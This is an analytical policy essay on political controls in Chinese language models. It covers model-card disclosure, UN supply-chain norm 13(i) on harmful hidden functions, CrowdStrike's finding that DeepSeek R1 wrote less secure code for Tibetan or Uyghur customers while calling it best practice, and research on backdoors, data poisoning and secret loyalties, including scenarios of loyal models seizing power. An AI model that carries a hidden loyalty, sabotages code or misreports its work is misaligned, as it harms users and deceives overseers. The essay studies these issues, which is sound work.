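A deployer can rely on a disclosure only if it describes the weights that she is going to use. The developer should therefore put it in the model card, where people who download the model will see it, and update it with each version. It would need to state:

- whether the developer knows of political controls in the weights themselves, apart from any filter on its own service
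- which categories of subject they affect, with a few examples of each
- whether the model refuses, leaves out facts or repeats a government's account, and how this varies by language
- which version the developer tested, when, and what has changed since the previous one.

A developer can disclose a content control without listing every refusal. Chinese developers already have to test public chatbots on political questions before filing, and they could publish a summary of the results without revealing the questions. They should also state in the summary that training may have affected other subjects, because a control can spread beyond the examples they used.

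The end user needs a shorter disclosure, which only the deployer can provide. For the history tutor, two sentences would do: "This tutor uses a Chinese model that may refuse questions about Chinese politics and modern history, or leave out facts that the Chinese government rejects. Check its answers on these subjects against another source." The firm should show this to schools before they buy the tutor and to pupils when they use it. A line in the terms of use about possible omissions would not be enough, since it gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

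Refusals are easy to mark, because the firm can have the tutor give the reason each time. Omissions are harder to mark, because a model that has learned to leave something out can't be trusted to point out the gap. The firm would need separate software that recognises the subject of a question and attaches the warning to the answer. This software would sometimes put a warning on a complete and accurate answer, and it would miss subjects the firm had not thought of, but it would give the pupil a reason to open her textbook in the cases the firm knew about.

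A Chinese developer might have trouble publishing even the few examples. A model card stating that the model omits the killings of June 1989 would itself mention them, and the company could expect the authorities to object. It might be able to publish only broad categories, such as those in DeepSeek's old agreement. The deployer would then have to test the model in every language its customers use to find the specific omissions, and tell the customers what it found.

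## When a hidden function counts as harmful under the UN norm

Under the United Nations norm on technology supply chains, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain's integrity so that end users can have "confidence in the security of ICT [information and communications technology] products". They should also seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques and "the use of harmful hidden functions". The norm doesn't define "harmful hidden functions" or mention AI or censorship.

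A group of governmental experts wrote the norm, which diplomats call norm 13(i), in 2015 as one of eleven on how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then agreed without a vote to call on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history of the later negotiations, Kastelic (2026) stresses that the eleven norms are voluntary and non-binding. A government doesn't break international law merely by ignoring one, though other governments can hold that against it. Cuba and Iran question even this limited authority, because most countries had no seat in the 2015 group.

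The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by a later group of experts, explains each norm. The group had members from 25 states, including China, Russia, the United States and Estonia, and adopted the report by consensus. China and the United States therefore both accepted the wording now at issue in the dispute about AI models.

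### What the guidance adds

According to paragraph 56, the norm is meant to promote "end user confidence and trust" in the ICT environment as a whole, which should be open, peaceful and secure. This purpose is broader than the norm itself, which concerns users' confidence in the security of products.

Paragraph 57 lists reasonable steps that a state can take, such as setting up a system for managing supply chain risks or encouraging good practice among vendors to build confidence in "the integrity and security of ICT products". The experts wanted the risk systems to be objective and impartial, and wanted all states to be able to compete on an equal footing. The paragraph therefore gives a government little support for banning a Chinese model over a hidden behaviour that the government tolerates in a domestic one.

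Paragraph 58 comes closest to a definition, with the phrase "harmful hidden functions, including backdoors". A backdoor in a router might let its maker copy the traffic or switch the router off. "Including" means that other functions can also qualify, but the experts named none. They suggested that states could require vendors to build safety and security into products, perhaps with independent certification, protect data and privacy, and prohibit harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "that may compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and networks".

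Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard goals of computer security. In a hospital, an outsider violates confidentiality by reading patients' records, integrity by changing a dose in one of them, and availability by shutting the system down.

The last measure is ambiguous because its words about confidentiality, integrity and availability may describe both the hidden functions and the vulnerabilities, or only the vulnerabilities. If they describe both, a state following the measure would prohibit only hidden functions that threaten systems and networks. If they describe only the vulnerabilities, the measure leaves open what makes a hidden function harmful. Even the first reading doesn't define a harmful hidden function, because the measure is one of three that states "can consider".

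### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading of the norm, only technical security counts. The argument has three premises:

1. The norm protects users' confidence in the security of ICT products.
2. Security here means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and networks.
3. A slanted answer leaves all three intact.

It follows that a model which quietly repeats a government's account contains no harmful hidden function, however misleading its answers are.

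The premise about confidence in security closely follows the norm's wording. Paragraph 56 mentions trust in the whole ICT environment, which could support a broader reading. But the 2021 experts described their guidance as a further layer of understanding, which suggests that they meant to explain the 2015 text rather than broaden it.

The premise about what security means rests partly on the disputed phrase in paragraph 58 and partly on the words around it. Lawyers often interpret a general term in light of the examples beside it, which here are backdoors and malicious tools. But the experts also recommended safeguards for privacy, and a company can invade its customers' privacy by misusing data they gave it willingly, without anyone breaking into a system. So the guidance extends a little beyond the three classic security goals, though not obviously to political content.

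In the United Nations report's chapter on threats, the experts also noted a "worrying increase" in states' use of covert information campaigns to influence other states. Supporters of a broader reading can point out that the experts clearly regarded covert content as a matter of international security. But the experts did not mention covert influence when they explained the supply chain norm, and that omission is better evidence of what the norm means.

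Slanted answers do leave security intact in ordinary cases. If an AI history tutor in an Irish school omits the killings of June 1989, nobody has read the pupil's files or taken down the school's network. Of the three security goals, only integrity might still apply.

### Whether integrity can cover the truth of an answer

In computer security, data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority. A model's weights therefore have integrity if the deployer receives exactly the file that the developer published, even if that file makes the model write falsehoods. Engineers can check this by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the developer's.

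Suppose instead that an intruder breaks into a site that hosts an American model and replaces the weights with a version that denies the killings. Even if its answers matched those of a Chinese model word for word, the weights would have lost their integrity, because neither the developer nor the deployer authorised the change. Data poisoning, in which an outsider plants misleading text in a developer's training data, also violates integrity. Integrity in this sense depends on who altered the product, so a developer who trains its own model to omit something has not violated it.

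The phrase in paragraph 57 about the integrity of products is looser, and might cover products that don't do what their suppliers claim. A thermometer lacks integrity in the everyday sense if its maker built it never to display more than 38 degrees, to reduce complaints about fevers, even though no intruder has touched it. The comparison with a model would be fair if a developer trained the model to leave out massacres but advertised it as a full and accurate guide to Chinese history. It would be less fair if the model card disclosed the omissions. Even under this broader reading, the fault is the difference between the product and its description, so a false answer would matter only because the supplier had led users to expect a true one.

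This is the broadest plausible reading of the word, and paragraph 57 supports it only weakly because that passage is about encouraging good practice among vendors. The guidance on hidden functions comes in the next paragraph, where "integrity" refers to systems and networks.

### The broad reading

On a broad reading, a state should also try to prevent concealed distortion in what a model tells people. The argument has four premises:

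1. The purpose of the norm is that end users can have confidence in ICT products.
2. What a language model gives its users is answers.
3. Concealed distortion of the answers defeats that confidence.
4. A hidden function that defeats the purpose of the norm is a harmful one.

The premise about purpose omits the words "the security of" from the norm. Paragraph 56 partly makes up for this omission, but relying on it means letting a general statement of purpose override the more specific sentence it was written to explain.

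The claim about answers is the strongest argument for the broad reading. A router carries messages that other people wrote, so its user needs to know only that it delivers them safely. A chatbot writes the message itself, and good network security doesn't help a pupil who can't rely on what it writes. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Brazil gave some support for applying the norms to new kinds of product. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), its delegate said the norms have stayed relevant because they focus on actions rather than specific technologies. That helps to establish that a model is an ICT product, but not that the norm protects the accuracy of its answers.

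The premise that distortion undermines users' confidence needs limits. Every model distorts something, and Meta's Llama picked up some of the Chinese government's narratives, apparently without Meta intending it. If any undisclosed slant were enough, every model would violate the norm. The premise is more reasonable if it covers only distortion that a developer caused or knowingly kept, and did not disclose. It also applies only to people who rely on the affected answers. A programmer who uses Qwen to sort invoices, for example, does not rely on its censored answers, so the censorship gives him no reason to lose confidence in it for that work.

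The last premise is too broad. A phone maker might secretly slow down its older phones, or a shopping app might hide bad reviews of its own products. Both practices are concealed and damage users' confidence, yet few people would call them threats to international security, and governments usually deal with them through consumer law. If every such practice counted as a harmful hidden function, the norm would become a worldwide consumer protection code, which its drafters gave no sign of wanting.

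The narrow reading therefore fits the text better. The broad reading describes a real injury to users, but its supporters have to remove some words from the norm and add others to make it cover that injury. A government can still require honest model cards under its own law, but it would have a weak case for saying that the UN norm already required them.

### Who would decide what counts as distortion

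A government could also abuse the broad reading. Suppose a kingdom forbids criticism of the royal family, and an American chatbot tells a user there about corruption at court. The government could claim that the developer trained the model on hostile newspapers, concealed this from users and so exported a harmful hidden function. Its complaint would have the same form as the Estonian intelligence service's complaint about DeepSeek. The complaints differ in whether the chatbot's answers were true, and the norm provides no way to settle that.

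China could make a similar claim. Its rules for public chatbots forbid content that harms the nation's image, so officials could describe a foreign model's accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown as a harmful function that the developer had hidden in the model.

Supporters of the broad reading could reduce this risk by making concealment the only test. An inspector would then check whether the developer had disclosed a control it knew about, without judging whether the model's answers were true. If it had not, the developer would have to add a notice but would not have to change the answers. The kingdom could demand a line in the model card about the sources of the model's training text, but could not cite the norm to have the criticism removed. Some risk would remain, because a hostile government could still reject every notice as inadequate.

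Norm 13(e) sets a further limit, that states should respect human rights online, including freedom of expression. Kastelic records that a few states, including Costa Rica, Czechia and the Netherlands, objected to practices such as blocking political content as contrary to this norm. Their view did not win consensus. At the July meeting, the Kenya ICT Action Network, speaking for several civil society groups, demanded that governments never use cybersecurity measures for censorship.

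### How states have treated content as a security matter

Russia has argued most openly that content belongs in these negotiations. In a written contribution of December 2021, which Kastelic reproduces in part, it proposed that states should not use information networks to run "information campaigns" or interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also applied this idea to the supply chain, proposing that states should prevent others from exploiting their dominance in technology to threaten a country's "political, economic and social security". A government that accepted this wording could treat a popular foreign chatbot as a supply chain threat because of its effect on public opinion.

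Russia has kept to this position. In July 2026, according to the newspaper Kommersant, Russian delegate Alexander Radovitsky said the greatest danger was the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and territorial integrity and to interfere in their internal affairs. In a related proposal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted states to control the companies and platforms under their jurisdiction, and to bear responsibility for intervening in other countries' "public order" if they did not.

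China's proposals combine the two approaches. China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed an international code of conduct for information security, which the 2021 experts noted but did not endorse. In its own paper of December 2021, China wanted states to have internet companies close websites that spread terrorist propaganda. This security measure targets content, though many Western governments would support some form of it.

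China's language on backdoors, however, is technical. The same paper proposes that companies should not install them "to illegally obtain users' data, control or manipulate users' systems and devices". The narrow reading also protects data, systems and devices. A control that makes a model omit a massacre takes no data, and it doesn't manipulate the user's device in any ordinary sense. The word "illegally" narrows the proposal further, because a function a government ordered under its own law would arguably not be illegal there. China can therefore condemn backdoors abroad and require political controls at home without contradicting its own definition.

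Another Chinese proposal, that technology companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate, is more awkward for Beijing. No Irish law requires a chatbot in Dublin to uphold China's core socialist values, so the proposal gives a Chinese company no reason to apply them there. It would forbid the company to do so only if Irish law did.

Western governments also treat content as a security matter. Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Germany joined the consensus on covert information campaigns in 2021. Estonia's intelligence service discussed DeepSeek's slanted answers in its annual security report, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded a study of guidance in Chinese models. At the July meeting, Romania complained of "hybrid and interference campaigns" and of attacks on democratic processes.

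These positions are compatible with the Western objection to blocking political content if the complaint is about covert conduct. A government can oppose a foreign state's secret campaign and still let its citizens read that state's newspapers. But it is inconsistent if it restricts a model for expressing opinions that the developer has openly described. Western officials who want to use the supply chain norm against Chinese models therefore have to show what was hidden. If they object only to what the models say, they adopt much of the Russian argument.

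### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 weights itself, without DeepSeek's service filters.

The team prepared 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they gave R1 a general instruction that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a customer, a place or both to this instruction, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 attempted every task five times under each of 121 versions of the instruction, including the plain one, for a total of 30,250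 attempts. The team also gave the same prompts to other models.

Another language model graded the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a person graded 85 of the answers by the same scheme, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With nothing added to the instruction, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

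In one example, R1 wrote a secure program to handle PayPal payments. When the prompt added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, read users' data by an insecure method and made errors that would have stopped the program from running. R1's reply to the user still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

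A follow-up test gave R1 a longer request for a web application connected with Uyghurs. R1 built a working sign-up form and a panel for managing accounts but added no login check, so any visitor could open the panel. The team repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much less serious.

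### How much the code finding can bear

The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks, because CrowdStrike compared 120 altered instructions with the plain one. If the figure comes from a single version of the instruction, it represents 68 vulnerable programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Assuming that the baseline also rests on 250 programs and that the programs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. Three or four of the 120 altered instructions could therefore be expected to show such a gap even if the added words had no effect.

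The effect is unlikely to have fallen on Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong by chance, however, and CrowdStrike reports that several additions had statistically significant effects. But it doesn't say which statistical test it used or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. It also gives no rate for the addition "run by the Islamic State", which would help to explain the result. If R1's code got worse for the Islamic State too, R1 might be writing worse code for groups that its training text condemns in general. CrowdStrike also doesn't give figures for how the same additions affected the Western models' code.

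CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. The Tibet result supports this view for a reason CrowdStrike doesn't mention. China governs Tibet, so a saboteur working for Beijing would have little reason to weaken the industrial control systems there.

CrowdStrike suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and this made its work worse for customers with those names. CrowdStrike did not test this, but researchers could do so by training political refusals into a model that has none and checking whether its code for Tibetan customers gets worse.

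CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. This differs from the thought suppression that Rager and colleagues described, in which the reasoning is empty. Falun Gong's programmers would notice a refusal and could switch to another model, but they might never notice a missing security check.

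CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and its article ends with an offer to try its products free. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of its finding. The manager of its data science team also presented the work on the company's podcast, in an episode recorded live at Fal.Con 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). Uren (2025) reported the finding in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the website Lawfare, but did not repeat the test. Other researchers can run a similar experiment because R1's weights are public and CrowdStrike lists the phrases it added, though not its 50 tasks.

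### The code finding under each reading

If the effect is real, it meets the narrow reading's test of harm. A stranger who opens an unprotected account panel can read private data, which breaches confidentiality, and change it, which breaches integrity. A weakness in an industrial control system could shut down a plant. Political controls can therefore still be relevant to the norm under the narrow reading, which excludes the slanted answer about Tibet but can include damage that the same training does to a Tibetan company's software.

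Under the broad reading, the slanted answer could count as harmful on its own, so R1 could fall within the norm even without the insecure code. The insecure code would still make the case easier to prove, because testers who disagree about Taiwan can agree that a panel without a login check is open to everyone.

On either reading, the remaining difficulty is the word "function". A side effect that nobody intended or knew about is a defect in the product, and norm 13(j) fits it better. Under that norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. If DeepSeek confirmed the weakness and kept releasing the same weights without a warning, the case for calling it a hidden function would be stronger, though it would still rest on what the company knew.

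| What the product does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly copies a user's files to a third party | harmful hidden function | harmful hidden function |
| Openly refuses to discuss Tiananmen | outside the norm | outside the norm, because the user can see the refusal |
| Leaves out the killings because of undisclosed training | outside the norm | harmful hidden function |
| Writes weak code for Uyghur customers because its developer intended it | harmful hidden function | harmful hidden function |
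| Writes weak code for them by accident | a vulnerability to report and repair | a vulnerability to report and repair |

The readings differ only on the undisclosed omission, which is the behaviour most tests of Chinese models have measured. CrowdStrike's evidence fits the last row best. Moving it up a row would require evidence of what DeepSeek intended, such as training examples that pair these customers with bad code.

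A visible refusal can also become a technical problem when a model works without supervision. For example, a clinic's AI booking agent might stop whenever a patient's notes mention Falun Gong. The patient would lose access to the service, and the clinic might not know why. Because the political control would affect availability, the narrow reading might cover it if the developer had concealed it. CrowdStrike tested requests for code, so its figures don't show how often this would happen.

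### What UN negotiators have said about AI models

A UN working group on ICT security, open to all member states, met from 2021 to 2025. According to Kastelic, delegations spoke more than 800 times about norms, and the supply chain was one of their major concerns. They proposed security certificates, labels for internet-connected devices and lists of software components. An Irish school could learn from a component list that its AI history tutor contains a Chinese model, which the firm's branding might conceal, but the list would not show what the model leaves out.

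In its final report, the group repeats the phrase "harmful hidden functions" and emphasises that companies have a role in preventing them. Kastelic's account of the supply chain debate contains no proposal to apply the phrase to political content in AI models. Bangladesh came closest with a separate proposal for a new norm, under which states would ensure that AI built into ICT systems on their territory was "transparent and accountable, not biased". South Africa proposed a norm against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. The group reached no consensus on any new norm.

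The final report does refer to AI in more general terms. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, notes that the report mentions the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the working group had no mandate to deal with AI, but its successor will probably give the subject more room.

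That successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent forum. The General Assembly endorsed the plan for it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The forum held its first full meeting on substantive issues in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and delegates discussed the norms on the second day.

In that discussion, China asked for new norms on several subjects, including the security risks of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. It also wanted common rules for supply chain security and opposed breaking up supply chains for political reasons. Switzerland preferred to carry out the existing norms, but wanted delegates to discuss data poisoning and the manipulation of AI systems. Italy described how its cybersecurity agency applies the supply chain norm through certification and trusted procurement, and Albania also mentioned certification. In the United Nations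 transcript, none of the four applies the norm to the political content of a model's answers. Their concerns were mostly technical and fit the narrow reading, though Switzerland's reference to manipulation could cover an outsider who tampers with a model to slant it.

A new norm on political content is unlikely to be adopted, because the forum works by consensus and many delegations want no new norms until states have carried out the existing ones. Governments could clarify the existing norm more quickly. Colombia invited states to publish their own interpretations of particular norms, so a government that favoured the broad reading could publish it. States are also still negotiating a voluntary checklist of practical steps for each norm, and the checklist could include disclosure of known content controls in AI models.

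Delegates can next raise the matter when the Global Mechanism's thematic groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. One group deals with emerging threats and technological developments, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

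## Whether a mandated control is a secret loyalty

A model that repeats a government's account can serve that government even if it contains no harmful hidden function under the narrow reading of the UN norm. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use a separate term, secret loyalty, for a model that advances a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They call the actor the principal, and their examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

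The team's summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have intentionally caused the model to do this. It also adds "other affected parties" to the people who should know, which might include a job applicant whom a model assesses. Without the condition about intention, any model that picked up a government's slant from old newspapers could count as secretly loyal to that government.

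The idea of a secret loyalty comes from work on coups. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could remove a would-be ruler's need for the cooperation of many people who can refuse. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse if they were secretly loyal to him. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) describes a later scenario of Davidson's, in which loyal models help to build their successors, pass the loyalty on and eventually take power for the principal. A chatbot that won't discuss Tibet does far less than that, so whether it has a secret loyalty depends largely on how broadly the term is defined.

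### How widely a loyalty activates and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first, activation breadth, is the range of situations in which the loyalty takes effect. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice of the paper, describes this range as running from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to continuous assessment by the model itself. The second, action space breadth, is how freely the model can decide what to do, from taking one action specified in advance to doing whatever it judges best for the principal.

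| Behaviour | When it activates | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | when a particular word or signal appears | one action that the attacker chose |
| Refusal on a listed subject | when the subject comes up | a stock reply |
| Narrative alignment across many subjects | in a wide range of conversations | writes its own answer, but keeps to an official position |
| Looking for chances to help a state | whenever the model sees an opportunity | whatever it thinks will help most |

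Narrative alignment can affect answers to a wide range of questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an answer from DeepSeek V3.2 that began with Australia and soon turned to China. A similar pattern appeared when researchers asked about human rights in Estonia, press freedom in the United States and Britain's view of the coup in Myanmar. But V3.2 may simply have learned to associate phrases such as "human rights" with official positions, so the range of affected answers doesn't show that the model is choosing how to help anyone.

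The researchers differ on whether a learned association can be a loyalty. In his article, Kwon says that an attacker who installs a backdoor specifies a behaviour, while one who installs a secret loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out how to pursue it. On that view, a refusal to discuss Tiananmen is not a loyalty, even if it is triggered by a question's meaning rather than by a single word. The later paper uses a broader definition that includes models that produce a fixed output for a principal.

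Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also define secret loyalties narrowly. They treat systematic political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties as three separate forms of subversion, and their example of the first is a model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party. They reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without a trigger, which they think current models can't do. The censorship that testers have found in Chinese models doesn't count as a secret loyalty under either narrow definition, so the question is open only under the broader one.

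### Whether anyone intended the slant

There is good evidence that R1 was deliberately trained to refuse, because somebody evidently wrote the stock wording of its refusals. The evidence is weaker for slanted answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled training text can slant even American models, so a slanted answer alone doesn't show deliberate training.

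The Chinese state intended its newspapers to promote its views to human readers, and their effect on an American model was probably a by-product. If a government instead published articles to change foreign models' output, the resulting slant would be intentional, and the developer might never find out. This would fit the definition of a secret loyalty better than most censorship does.

Even when a company deliberately trains a control, the intention behind it may be divided between people. Suppose an official writes a rule to protect the party's reputation, and an engineer trains a model to follow it so that the company's chatbot can pass a test. The official never touches the model, and the engineer may not care whom its refusals benefit. Together they have still made the model protect the party's reputation on purpose, since dividing the work doesn't seem to remove the intention.

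A control that a company trained into its model to satisfy the rule therefore meets the condition, but a slant that nobody put there does not. An inherited slant that the company knowingly kept is less clear, because the company intended the result but didn't cause it.

### Party, state or company

The Chinese state is the obvious candidate for principal, because its regulator issued the rules and can suspend a service that breaks them. Colville and colleagues instead connect the slant to information guidance, a Communist Party policy. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes this guidance as a core design requirement in China's domestic AI governance system.

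Because the party leads the state, an answer that serves one usually serves the other. Their interests differ most clearly over the party's own record. An honest account of the famine during the Great Leap Forward would embarrass the party without making China less secure, and R1 censored most of the questions that Naseh and colleagues asked about that period. On history, at least, the censorship seems more likely to serve the party than the state.

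The developer also has a commercial interest in complying. Early in 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reported that the regulator had approved 40 models and applications for commercial use. A company that fails the security evaluation loses access to the Chinese public, so self-interest is enough to explain why it would train a model to refuse.

But a person's reason for doing a job can differ from the interest the job serves. A printer who makes a candidate's leaflets only for the money still helps the candidate. In a Chinese chatbot, a refusal serves the company as well as the party, because the company could lose its approval over a forbidden answer. When a firm in Dublin runs the same weights on its own servers, the Chinese developer gains little from each refusal, while the party still avoids the criticism. The party and the state it leads are therefore the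 more convincing principal for controls in exported weights.

### Whether obeying a speech rule advances an interest

In a loose sense, a model advances the interests of anyone who benefits from what it does. A model that declines to reproduce song lyrics benefits record companies, yet few people would call it loyal to them. By that loose standard, nearly every content control would count as a loyalty.

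Kwon's article sets a much higher standard. A secretly loyal model has to represent who the principal is and what he wants, notice opportunities to help him, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action. One way to test for this is to find cases where following the rule would not help the principal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports that Chinese models were reluctant to help organise collective action even when it supported the government. A model trying to help the government would presumably have agreed. CrowdStrike says R1 wrote weaker code for industrial systems in Tibet, which would not help Beijing either.

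A model with a mandated control would also behave differently from a secretly loyal one if the government changed its position. If Beijing reversed its stance on a border dispute, a copy of R1 downloaded in 2025 would keep repeating the old stance, whereas a loyal model that learned of the change would probably adopt the new one.

A purchasing decision might be a better test than a history question. Suppose a ministry in Nairobi asks a Chinese model to compare two bids for a phone network, one from a Chinese company and one from a Swedish one. Nothing in China's rules for chatbots obviously covers the comparison. A model with only the mandated controls should compare the bids as it would compare a Swedish bid with a Finnish one. A model loyal to the Chinese state might exaggerate the weaknesses of the Swedish bid if it expected nobody to notice.

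The broader definition of secret loyalty needs a standard between these. A reasonable one is that the behaviour benefits a specific actor and that someone designed it to do so. A denial that Uyghur detention camps exist can qualify, because it shields the Chinese government from criticism and the rules forbid content that harms the nation's image. A refusal to promote terrorism, which the same article of the Measures requires, doesn't qualify because it protects people in general. So even under the broader definition, only some of the mandated controls serve a principal.

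### Whether a published law makes the loyalty overt

Kwon and colleagues distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. Secret ones are harder to deal with because their creators design them to escape such oversight.

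Anyone can read and object to China's published rules, as they can with a model spec. But unlike a spec, the Measures do not describe a particular developer's models, so they fall well short of adequate disclosure for a deployer outside China.

However, the controls have drawn scrutiny and market pressure. Journalists reported DeepSeek's censorship, governments measured it, and Perplexity offered an alternative. There is also little sign that DeepSeek designed the controls to fool foreign testers, since R1 gave researchers the same stock replies it gave other users. In these respects, the controls are more like an overt loyalty.

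Oversight is weaker once another company puts its own name on the model, because customers can't press a company about a political slant they don't know exists. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined models that Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones and found that some kept what they call Chinese political correctness. Colville and colleagues likewise found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance.

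Taken literally, the definition of a secret loyalty covers only loyalties that nobody has disclosed to operators, auditors, users or others affected. Telling any one of these groups would then make the loyalty overt, even if the only auditors who knew worked for the principal. It is more sensible to ask about each group separately, because the same control can be overt to one person and secret from another. Chinese regulators know about the controls, a deployer probably knows that they exist, and the customer in Osaka may know nothing about them.

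*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* takes the stricter view that the loyalty must be concealed from other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". This covers an intruder or rogue employee who tampers with a company's model, but not a control that the company itself trained into the model to satisfy a regulator, even if it tells its customers nothing.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

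In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and replied "Palestine".

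The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) mentions that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. It did not search for them when someone asked for the best type of mango.

Grok's system prompt, the instructions that xAI places before every conversation, did not mention Musk's opinions. It instructed Grok to look for sources that represented all sides of a controversy. On 15 July, xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis. Two days earlier, xAI had written in the prompt that it did not want Grok to rely on its developers' public statements, and that it was working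 on a fix to the underlying model.

xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour unintended. But Willison had already guessed much the same cause, and the reasoning that Grok displayed fits it. The system prompt can't rule out that someone trained the habit into the weights. The Decoder notes that xAI had not published system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Grok therefore had an identifiable principal, but nobody has proved that anyone intended it to serve him.

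Grok came closer to loyalty than a censored Chinese model does in one respect. It looked up Musk's current views, so its answers could change when he changed his mind. This behavior was also easier to detect, because users could watch Grok search, as Willison told the Associated Press. The table below applies the three conditions to Grok and four other cases.

| Case | Did someone intend it? | Who benefits? | Is it undisclosed? |
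|---|---|---|---|
| R1's refusals in DeepSeek's app | very probably | party, state and DeepSeek | only in part, since users can see the refusals |
| Slanted answers from downloaded Chinese weights | in some cases | mainly party and state | largely, for users who don't know the subject |
| The same slant in a Japanese company's product | in some cases, by the Chinese developer | mainly party and state | yes, unless the Japanese company tells its customers |
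| Slant that Meta's Llama picked up from Chinese text | no evidence | party and state | yes, though Meta may not have known |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions | no evidence | Musk or xAI | xAI hadn't announced it, but users could see it |

The Japanese product comes closest to a secret loyalty, if the Chinese developer trained the slant deliberately. The model would have little freedom to act on that loyalty, since it can give a customer a distorted account of Xinjiang but does not plan anything on Beijing's behalf. The Japanese company need not share the developer's intention, and could include the loyalty in its own product without knowing.

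### Testing for loyalty to a known principal

Kwon points out that there are only so many actors to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal, so a tester looking for a secret loyalty can start with a list of suspects. This is an advantage over looking for an unknown backdoor, where the tester may have no idea what triggers it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials in several countries and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider at the leading companies raises the number to between 500 and 2,000.

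Ruling out a secret loyalty to even one suspected actor takes a lot of work. The tester has to compare how the model treats that actor with how it treats others in many situations, and separate consistent favouritism from chance. Kwon and colleagues report that standard audits have missed narrow secret loyalties that researchers trained into models for study.

Testers know more at the start when a control is mandated, because they know the principal and the published rules list the kinds of answer that companies must prevent. They can turn each item on the list into questions, ask them in several languages, and ask matching questions about another country. They can discover that a model denies a well-documented massacre without seeing the companies' secret keyword lists.

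Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion for a similar reason. The bias appears consistently, so evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. They cite the US State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench, a set of tests for this purpose. They are a little too confident, because a test in one language can miss a slant that appears in another. They acknowledge that a government's verdict on bias is easy to politicise.

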